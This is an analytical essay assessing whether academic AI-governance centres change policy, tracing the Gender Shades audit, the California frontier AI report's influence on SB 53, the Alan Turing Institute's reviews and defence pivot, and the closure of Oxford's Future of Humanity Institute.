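The problem was already partly public before the *Gender Shades* audit. In 2015 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported that nine gender-classification algorithms all did worse on women. Two years later, the three products in *Gender Shades* still had that fault. The companies would presumably have fixed it eventually, but the audit very probably brought the fixes forward by months and perhaps by years.

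### Objections to the Gender Shades result

Buolamwini worked on both audits, so in the follow-up she was in a sense reporting her own success. This matters less than it would for a claim about influence, because others could repeat the error-rate measurements with the same public portraits.

More seriously, the companies may have tuned their software to this particular test. Buolamwini and Gebru hadn't given them the photographs, but the paper contained enough detail for a company to rebuild the collection. Software that does well on formal portraits of politicians may do worse on dim security video.

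The scoring rule also makes a large difference. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. IBM had counted only the faces on which its software was at least 99% confident. Customers would get IBM's lower rate if they set the same cut-off, but the higher rate if they accepted every answer.

The audit also tested a fairly minor task, guessing a person's sex. Police mostly want to match a face to a name, which is a different task. When NIST later tested 189 face-recognition algorithms, many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. The improvements after *Gender Shades* evidently hadn't solved that problem across the industry.

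It is harder to say whether anybody is better off. Some critics of facial analysis don't want it to work well on everyone, because accurate software makes surveillance easier. One attempted remedy also caused harm, because IBM assembled a more diverse set of faces from photographs people had posted on Flickr without expecting this use.

In June 2020 IBM left the facial-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft refused to sell the technology to police until there was a federal law regulating it. Campaigners and Senator Kamala Harris had cited the *Gender Shades* audit in letters about facial recognition. But the companies acted more than two years after the audit, during nationwide protests over racial injustice, and the protests were probably the more immediate cause.

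On the scale, there is therefore good evidence that *Gender Shades* changed companies' conduct, but only disputed evidence that it improved outcomes. It also succeeded under favourable conditions, none of which apply to most governance advice. The fault was measurable, the products were on public sale, and the remedy let the companies keep selling them.

### The California report

Deborah Raji later joined the writing group for a more typical piece of governance advice, which followed SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener. According to the California legislature's Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), the bill would have required developers of frontier models to adopt safety protocols before training, install a way to shut a model down, assess its risks and submit to outside audits. It would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

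Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, asking for an approach based on evidence. The same month he asked three people to advise him: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford HAI, the Berkeley computing dean Jennifer Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Li had publicly opposed the bill in August.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers should publish how they manage risks and outsiders should be able to check. It took no position on any particular bill. The team published a draft on 18 March 2025, received more than 60 responses and released the final version on 17 June. Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September.

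Nearly everyone involved connected the law with the report. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) called the report a "roadmap". The report's three leaders wrote more cautiously that the law "moves us towards" their principles, in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), also found that SB 53 adopted key elements of the report.

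These statements are weaker evidence than they look, because both men had a motive to credit the report whether or not it had changed their plans. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill and needed a reason to sign the next one. Wiener needed Newsom's signature, and presenting the bill as the work of the governor's own experts was an obvious way to get it. *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), published by Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, gives a different account, crediting a "multi-year campaign" by Wiener and three advocacy groups.

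### Comparing the recommendations with the clauses

The drafts of SB 53 are more informative than the speeches. Wiener introduced the bill on 7 January 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). In April, its only main provisions were protections for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025). Safety campaigners were disappointed that Wiener had left out SB 1047's reporting and auditing duties, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

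| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53, spring 2025 | California report, June 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Required | Absent | Developers should publish risks and safeguards | Large developers must publish a plan and follow it |
| Tests before release | Risk assessments required | Absent | Developers should publish results | Developers must publish a report on each new model |
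| Incident reports | Required | Absent | Compulsory for developers, optional for users | Compulsory for developers, optional for the public |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected | Protection, perhaps beyond breaches of law | Protection for some employees |
| Outside assessment | Audits required | Absent | Legal protection for independent testers | No audits and no such protection |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned | Not among the main principles | Planned |

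Wiener added the first three duties in the table after the final report came out. He amended the bill on 8 July, three weeks after the report's publication (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), and again in September. This timing is consistent with the report having influenced the bill. It is also consistent with Wiener having always wanted these duties and waiting for a document that would make them acceptable to Newsom.

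SB 53 matches the advice most closely on incident reporting. Bommasani and colleagues had advised starting with a narrow list of harms, requiring developers to report and letting users report voluntarily, and SB 53 does all three. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat.

The law mostly departs from the advice on who must comply. Bommasani and colleagues warned against relying on the amount of computing used in training, since it is a poor guide to risk, and against using general measures of company size. SB 53 covers developers that have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The state's technology department must recommend updates every year, which partly follows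 the advice to keep such thresholds adaptable. Chamber of Progress, an industry group that opposed the bill, argued for thresholds based on what a model can do and how people use it. On this point, the group was closer to the academics than the bill's author was.

In the last weeks, after bargaining with industry, Wiener accepted amendments that limited which whistleblowers were protected and what they could report, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The final clause covers employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) explains. The Public Press article overstates the report's position when it says the report recommended protection for all employees, contractors and third parties. Bommasani and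 colleagues wrote that wider coverage could bring more accountability but would also cost more, and they left the choice to legislators.

The "verify" recommendation was the least successful. Bommasani and colleagues devoted a section to independent assessment and asked for a safe harbour for researchers who test models without the developer's permission. The signed law mainly relies on developers to describe their own practices. It doesn't require companies to use outside evaluators, though they may have to disclose whether they did.

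### What would probably have passed anyway

The whistleblower clause and CalCompute would very likely have passed without the report. Both were in the bill before the team published its draft report, SB 1047 had contained versions of both, and the Senate approved the narrow bill by 37 votes to none in May. The report may have helped keep the whistleblower clause in the bill, but it can't be the clause's source.

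The advice's effect on the requirement to publish safety plans is harder to judge, because the idea wasn't new. SB 1047 had included it, and many developers had promised something similar at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Legislators in New York and Illinois were working on comparable bills, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge. New York's legislature passed its version, the RAISE Act, on 12 June 2025, five days before the final California report. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the New York and California laws. New York's legislature passed its bill without a report from Newsom's advisers, so California's might have done the same.

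But California's governor had already said no. The report probably contributed most by changing what he could accept as evidence. His advisers argued that evidence includes simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries, when they might have told him to wait until AI had caused serious harm. They pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage. In the final version, they added that evidence of risks from biological weapons and loss of control had grown since their March draft. Wiener's office quoted the report on those risks to justify the bill.

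One of the team's leaders had opposed SB 1047, so the team was not certain to reach that conclusion. This counts against the suspicion that Newsom ordered the answer he wanted. But he chose the advisers, and a report would also have been useful to him if he had meant to sign a milder bill all along.

The report probably made California more likely to pass a transparency law in 2025, and it probably shaped the incident-reporting clause. There is only a weak case that California would never have passed such a law without it. Better evidence would have to come from Newsom's private papers, or from former aides willing to say what he planned before June.

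Dividing the credit among centres is harder still. The writers included many people from Stanford and Berkeley, and the reviewers included Bengio and a researcher from GovAI, but all of the writers took part as individuals, not on behalf of their institutions. CHAI supported the bill separately. Stanford HAI can fairly say that its co-director led the work, but listing SB 53 among the institute's own achievements would overstate its role.

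### Whether SB 53 has changed conduct

The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and a developer that breaks it can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so it has more force than the voluntary principles that Munn called toothless. But its supporters argued in 2025 that the duties were minimal compared with what the large companies already did voluntarily. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a developer can meet the transparency duty with a system card, the document that companies already publish about a new model's tests and risks. If the supporters were right, the law will have changed little about what careful companies publish. Its main effect would be to prevent them from quietly ending the practice, and that effect would be visible only when a company wanted to end it.

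Incident reports are the best place to look for new behaviour, because companies have reasons to keep failures to themselves. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. An empty summary could mean either that there were no serious incidents or that developers had not reported them. For now, there is strong evidence that the California report has been cited and reasonable evidence that its advice has been partly adopted. Evidence of better outcomes may take years, particularly because the law is about catastrophes, which it defines as events that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

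### Findings that should change a critic's mind

Critics who think the centres change nothing should already accept that *Gender Shades* is an exception, but they can reasonably say that one famous audit proves little about ordinary advice. Researchers could repeat the design by testing ten products and naming five of them at random. If the named products had improved much more a year later, the result would be harder to dismiss, because random choice would remove the main weakness of the comparison with Amazon and Kairos.

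A centre could run a similar experiment on its own advice. It could list 20 recommendations it considers equally good, choose ten by lottery, and promote only those in its meetings and briefings. If officials adopted clearly more of the ten than of the rest, critics could no longer attribute the centre's successes to picking causes that would have won anyway. Few centres would want to leave ten good recommendations unpromoted, but most don't have the staff to promote all their recommendations anyway.

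Critics should be less sceptical that advice made a difference in California if Newsom's records show that he meant to veto any compulsory transparency and changed his mind after reading the report. They should also be less sceptical if a summary of incidents reveals dangerous failures that developers had kept secret, especially if someone then fixed them.

### Findings that should change a defender's mind

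The case that advice made a difference would be weaker if the ten promoted recommendations did no better than the ten held back, if unnamed products improved as fast as named ones, or if governments that never consulted a centre adopted the same clauses at about the same time. New York's bill is a mild example of the last, though academics may have advised legislators there too.

Another test is which recommendations become law. SB 53 requires large companies to publish plans that they were largely producing already. It left out protection for independent testers and gave whistleblowers less than it might have. One law can't establish a pattern, but if the next several academic reports end the same way, with officials adopting what the industry already accepts and dropping what it resists, the centres' defenders should conclude that the centres mostly supply respectable wording for decisions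 others have made.

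## How funders and universities have judged two institutes

Funders and universities can't wait years to find out whether a centre's advice changed anything before they decide whether to renew its grant or contract. Two British cases suggest that these decisions are mostly based on things other than the advice. The Alan Turing Institute has survived several years of critical reviews and ministerial pressure, while Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024.

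### The 2024 review of the Turing Institute

The Turing's core funding comes from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of UKRI. In 2023 EPSRC asked a panel of seven to review the institute's first five years and its plans for the next five. EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) lists four criteria: the quality of the institute's programme, its strategy, its leadership and management, and its "added value", including its impact. Advice to government was only part of the "added value" criterion.

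The panel was independent of the institute's management but had ties to others with an interest in the institute. Two members worked for the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, a partner of the Turing. The EPSRC official who would receive the recommendations sat with the panel as an adviser.

The panel praised the research. One project produced an AI system that could control a section of airspace in live trials, and another forecast Arctic sea ice six months ahead using far less computing than older methods. The panel was much less happy with how the institute was run. Under the founding agreement every board member had a veto, so decisions were slow, and the founding universities kept their power although they no longer provided core funding. Academics elsewhere complained that the Turing competed with them for grants when it was supposed to bring them together.

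The panel also found it hard to tell how the institute had spent its core grant. UKRI's auditors gave only "limited assurance" about its handling of research money, partly because staff had not filled in timesheets consistently. The institute therefore couldn't show that the wages it charged to projects matched the hours people had worked. The funder, EPSRC, was partly to blame because it had been giving the institute money one year at a time, which the panel said had made long-term planning risky.

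Even so, the panel recommended five more years of funding, at a minimum of £15 million a year, on four conditions: new governance, a clearer strategy, a plan for carrying it out and a five-year financial plan. The chief executive, Jean Innes, welcomed the review and said the institute had already rewritten its constitutional documents. UKRI agreed a package of £100 million over five years, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory'*. That averages £20 million a year, a third more than the panel's minimum.

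The panel heard contradictory evidence about the institute's advice to government. Some departments trusted the Turing and used its work. Others said it couldn't always respond in the way or at the speed they needed, and lending staff to departments hadn't solved the problem. The panel also noted some concern that the institute had no single quality-control function for all the advice and technology that carried its name.

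The institute passed its review without anyone having decided how much its advice to government should matter. The panel declined to say whether advising should be one of the institute's main jobs, and left that to ministers and funders. It warned that advising at scale would take a different kind of staff and much more money.

### Calls to wind it down

The former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague had already recommended winding down the institute's functions because they thought it had failed to keep Britain at the cutting edge of AI, as Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024) reported. In July 2025 a think tank, the Centre for British Progress, said the institute had spread itself too thinly across subjects from health to ethics and had neglected defence, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute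 must be rebuilt from ground up says think tank* (2025). It wanted to replace the whole board of trustees.

These complaints are mainly about research and priorities. An institute could fall far behind Google in building models and still give a hospital regulator good advice about using them. But one criticism does concern advice. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) reported that researchers and former staff blamed the Turing for failing to prepare the government for major developments in the technology. It would be a serious failure for a national adviser if the institute's experts did not anticipate large language models, or did but didn't tell ministers. Deciding whether this happened would require the institute's briefings from before ChatGPT's release, which the critics did not produce.

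### Kyle's letter

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to the Alan Turing Institute's chair, Douglas Gurr, asking the institute to put defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" first. He also suggested changing its leadership. According to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*, further government investment would depend on the institute delivering his vision, and its long-term funding could be reviewed the following year. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* quotes him as saying that work outside defence would have to be "reoriented" to support the new focus.

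The institute agreed in August. Innes and Gurr told Kyle that it would "step up" its defence work and that protecting the country was its duty. They said it would keep some health and environment projects where these suited the aims of the government or private funders (Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025)).

Ninety-three staff had already signed a letter at the end of 2024 saying they lacked confidence in the Alan Turing Institute's leadership. Whistleblowers later complained to the Charity Commission that leaders had misused public money and failed to deliver the institute's mission. About 50 of the more than 400 employees learned that they might lose their jobs, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure*. The institute said an independent investigation of an earlier complaint had found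 no concerns. UKRI said it had passed that complaint to the institute's whistleblowing team and hadn't investigated it directly.

Innes announced her resignation on 4 September, saying that the reorganisation was nearly complete and it was time for someone new. One employee told Times Higher Education that her departure would not be enough, because other senior people had been there years longer.

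Kyle's letter probably had more effect on what the institute's remaining money was for than on how many projects survived. Computer Weekly attributed the removal of 78 projects to the letter, but the chief scientist, Mark Girolami, had said in April, three months before it, that the institute would keep only 22 of its 104 projects. Management had been planning large cuts under its own strategy, and the 2024 panel had asked it to say which activities it would stop.

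People on both sides of the dispute also had something to gain. Some of the staff who criticised the institute's direction were defending their own jobs. Louis Mosley, the head of Palantir UK, which sells software to the armed forces, told the BBC that the move towards defence was a good idea.

### How independent the institute was

The minister Lord Vallance described the government's role in two different ways. On 18 September 2025, he told the House of Lords that the government was working closely with UKRI and the institute to deliver Kyle's vision. The next day, when a peer asked about the possible closure of the institute's Public Policy Programme, he replied in writing that the Turing was an independent organisation handling its consultations internally.

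Both statements can be true. The institute is legally a charity with its own trustees, and no minister can order it to close a programme. But trustees who depend on a minister for most of their core budget will take his wishes seriously. After Innes resigned, Gurr and other leaders allegedly told staff at a meeting that ministers were not interested in digital society and policy, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). A spokesperson for Kyle's former department defended its involvement, saying that an institute so reliant on public money should expect "some kind of input" from government.

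Taxpayers pay for the institute, so elected ministers may reasonably prefer that it research cyber-defence rather than map urban trees. That argument is less convincing for advice on how to regulate AI, because the government receives the advice and may not like it. Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who did not object to defence work in itself, told Times Higher Education that the country needed "dispassionate advice" on the ethical use of AI, and accused ministers of delaying regulation.

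The 2024 panel said a national institute should be impartial and free of vested interests. To achieve this, it proposed removing the founding universities' vetoes, but it proposed no comparable protection from ministers. It also noted that defence partnerships might conflict with responsible innovation, which matters more now that defence is the priority. An institute that builds AI for the armed forces may find it awkward to publish a report advising them not to use it.

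The evidence indicates that ministers influenced which subjects the institute would study, much as a company can by choosing which professors to fund. It does not show that a minister changed a finding.

### What the policy programme had produced

The political scientist Helen Margetts founded the Public Policy Programme in 2018 to help governments use data and AI. Its best-known work is guidance on AI ethics and safety for the public sector, which it published in 2019 with two government bodies, the Office for Artificial Intelligence and the Government Digital Service. The table lists its main products for public bodies and the best evidence that anyone adopted them.

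| Work | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Ethics and safety guidance (2019) | Became the government's official guidance for the public sector |
| Guidance on explaining decisions made with AI (2020) | The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, co-wrote it |
| Advice on online safety | The institute and LSE say it informed the Online Safety Act |
| Governance framework (2024) | Written for the Department for Business and Trade to use with its own staff |
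| Method for assessing AI's risks to human rights (2024) | A Council of Europe committee adopted it as a non-binding tool |

The institute's 2019 guidance has the strongest evidence of uptake. The ethics chapter of the UK Government's *A guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector* is a summary of it, and tells readers to consult the full version before acting. According to the Alan Turing Institute (2024), the guidance also led to a longer series of workbooks for civil servants.

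The framework for the trade department is more specific than most lists of principles. The Alan Turing Institute's *Process Based Governance in Action* (2024) explains to project teams how to apply ethical principles while they design, build and introduce a system. Mittelstadt said AI ethics lacked this kind of help.

The Alan Turing Institute announced in December 2024 that the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, had adopted a framework developed by the institute's researchers. The minutes of the Council of Europe committee confirm that it adopted the framework and heard a presentation by the Turing team. But the adoption is less significant than it sounds, because the minutes also describe the framework as legally non-binding, so governments can ignore it.

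There is less evidence of changed conduct. The EPSRC review repeats a claim that a dozen departments had put the 2019 guidance into practice, but this comes from a list of highlights the institute supplied. It includes no information on whether any department dropped or changed a system as a result. The claim about the Online Safety Act also comes from interested parties, namely the institute and LSE (2026), the London university that was announcing Margetts's appointment. It is also uncertain how much difference the institute's work on the guidance made, since the two government bodies that helped publish it might have produced something similar without the institute.

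Still, this is a better record than most ethics centres have. Public bodies asked for much of the work and put their own names on some of it.

### Where the policy staff went

The programme's two directors, Margetts and Cosmina Dorobantu, had left by September 2025. They now lead LSE's Data Science Institute, which they are turning into an institute for technology and society. Two more of the programme's staff, Florian Ostmann and Chris Thomas, followed them in March 2026. Ostmann had run the Turing's work on AI governance and its part in the AI Standards Hub, a government-backed partnership that helps people take part in writing technical standards. Thomas had regularly advised British regulators on AI, according to LSE.

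The institute still has a web page for the programme, but the latest achievement listed is from February 2025. The institute's October 2026 job advertisement did not list ethics or public policy among its missions.

Either side can cite the move. Defenders of the programme can say that the Turing lost people who knew how to work with government, and that relationships with officials take years to rebuild. But Kyle and the 2024 panel both wanted the institute to do work that no single university could. If Margetts's team does equally good work at LSE, the Turing may have been right to leave that work to others. The country would then have lost little advice, though someone else would be paying for it.

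### Value for money

UKRI reviewed the institute again in 2026. Its *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, published in April, reports "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but concludes that value for money and strategic alignment were "not yet satisfactory". The reviewers recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. They also wanted stronger governance, the return of outside scientific scrutiny, and better relations with the people the institute was meant to serve.

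A laboratory can do excellent science and still be poor value for money if its papers cost three times as much as its rivals' or cover subjects its funder didn't want. But the reviewers also recommended that the institute agree a framework for value for money with EPSRC, which suggests that the two had not settled how to measure what the institute was failing at. UKRI's summary gives no calculation of costs and benefits, and the 2024 panel had already found it hard to connect the core grant to particular results.

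Advice is especially hard to value in this way. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ethics guide costs £500,000 to write and 12 departments use it. If each would otherwise have spent £100,000 on its own guide, the institute has saved the public £700,000 (£1.2 million − £500,000). If they would otherwise have done nothing, the guide has saved them no money, and an evaluator would have to estimate the value of the harm it prevented, such as people wrongly losing a benefit because of faulty software.

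The answer also depends on what the funder wants. Under the strategy that the 2024 panel reviewed, one of the institute's three goals was to improve public debate, partly by advising policymakers. An ethics guide clearly served that goal, but it does much less for a mission centred on defence. The same guide at the same price could therefore go from good value to poor value when the mission changes.

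UKRI gave the institute until September 2026 to produce a plan and measures of success, which independent reviewers would then assess. George Williamson took over as chief executive in May, after Gurr had left to chair the competition regulator. In November, Times Higher Education reported "positive progress" on value for money and said reviewers thought the institute was on the right trajectory. Progress in seven months is creditable, but it means the institute is getting closer to what its funder asked for. Since the funder had asked for a focus on defence, the finding is hardly evidence of how good or bad the institute's advice on AI regulation is.

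### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, including existential risk. It was much smaller than the Turing, and its ideas were far more distinctive. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the possibility of losing control of advanced AI to a wide audience, and his colleague Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) did something similar for existential risk in general. FHI researchers also helped to develop longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time.

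GovAI was part of FHI during its first years at Oxford, and many people who now work on AI safety spent time at FHI or took up its questions. In 2018 FHI researchers worked with Cambridge, OpenAI and others on a report about malicious uses of AI. The report correctly predicted that AI would make tailored phishing emails cheaper and fake video more convincing.

FHI was part of the Faculty of Philosophy, and relations between the two deteriorated. According to the institute, the faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom called the closure "death by bureaucracy" and left the university.

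Anders Sandberg, a long-serving researcher at FHI, wrote in the institute's final report that a fast-moving group had fitted badly into an organisation with rigid rules and slow decisions. He said it took 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. But he also accepted that FHI was partly to blame, because it had not put enough effort into university politics or its relationship with the faculty, and had several times misjudged how its messages would come across.

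Oxford said much less. It said that it regularly considers how best to structure its research and had decided, after doing so, to close the institute. It acknowledged FHI's important contribution to an emerging field and expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work. It did not publicly dispute the 308 emails or say what the faculty thought FHI had done wrong, so most of the available detail comes from FHI's side.

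Lack of money doesn't explain the closure. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of up to about £13 million in 2018, and a freeze on fundraising makes sense only if there were funds to raise. The faculty may have had a good reason for the freeze, since it was responsible for the people it employed and may not have wanted a group with large private grants to grow faster than it could supervise. Without the faculty's records, it is impossible to say whether it was prudent or obstructive.

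### Criticisms of FHI's ideas and its director

FHI had many critics outside Oxford. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former supporter of longtermism, argues that it can justify neglecting people who are suffering now for the sake of huge numbers of people who may never exist. Torres also links the movement's interest in enhancing humans to the history of eugenics. Many longtermists reply that preventing a pandemic or an AI catastrophe would also protect people alive today.

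In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for an email he had sent to a mailing list in the 1990s, which contained a racial slur and claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. He said he rejected what he had written. Critics thought the apology inadequate, partly because he declined to take a position on whether genes contributed to differences between groups. Oxford condemned the email and investigated. According to Bostrom, the university told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

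Neither this episode nor the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a prominent donor to longtermist causes, could have started the dispute. The freeze began in 2020, more than two years before the email became public, and FTX collapsed in November 2022. The episode may still have reduced support for FHI within the university before the institute closed.

An official choosing someone to advise on how AI affects different racial groups would have good reason to ask about the email. But it provides very little evidence about whether an FHI paper on pandemics or AI-assisted phishing was correct.

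### Why survival and closure don't settle the question

Scientific quality evidently didn't decide either case. Oxford did not claim that FHI's research was poor, and UKRI praised the Turing's science while demanding large changes. The Turing got into difficulty partly because it had too many projects and slow governance, and partly because ministers came to want something else. FHI got into difficulty because it couldn't get on with Oxford. An institute can correct poor administration or change its subject, as the Turing has been doing, without its advice improving.

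Administration affects advice in some ways. A department that needs an answer within a week can't use an institute that takes a month to approve a contract, and without an institute-wide system of quality control, the standard of the Turing's advice could have varied between teams. But a well-run institute could still give ministers no new information.

The advisers also fared differently from their institutes. Several of the Turing's most experienced policy advisers now work at LSE, although the Turing itself survived. GovAI left FHI before it closed and still advises governments. In November 2023, around the time the Faculty of Philosophy was deciding not to renew FHI's last contracts, the British government hosted the Bletchley Park summit on the dangers of advanced AI. ChatGPT and many other researchers had made ministers pay attention, so the summit was not FHI's own achievement. But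 it shows that governments had not lost interest in FHI's subject, so that can't be why Oxford closed it.

To judge the advice itself, a funder would have to ask the people who received it. For the Turing, the funder would find the dozen departments said to have used the 2019 guidance, look at a few of their AI projects, and ask which decisions would have been different without it. For FHI, the funder would ask the officials its researchers briefed. The 2024 panel did interview several people in government, and their disagreement about the Turing was among the panel's most useful findings about the institute's advice.
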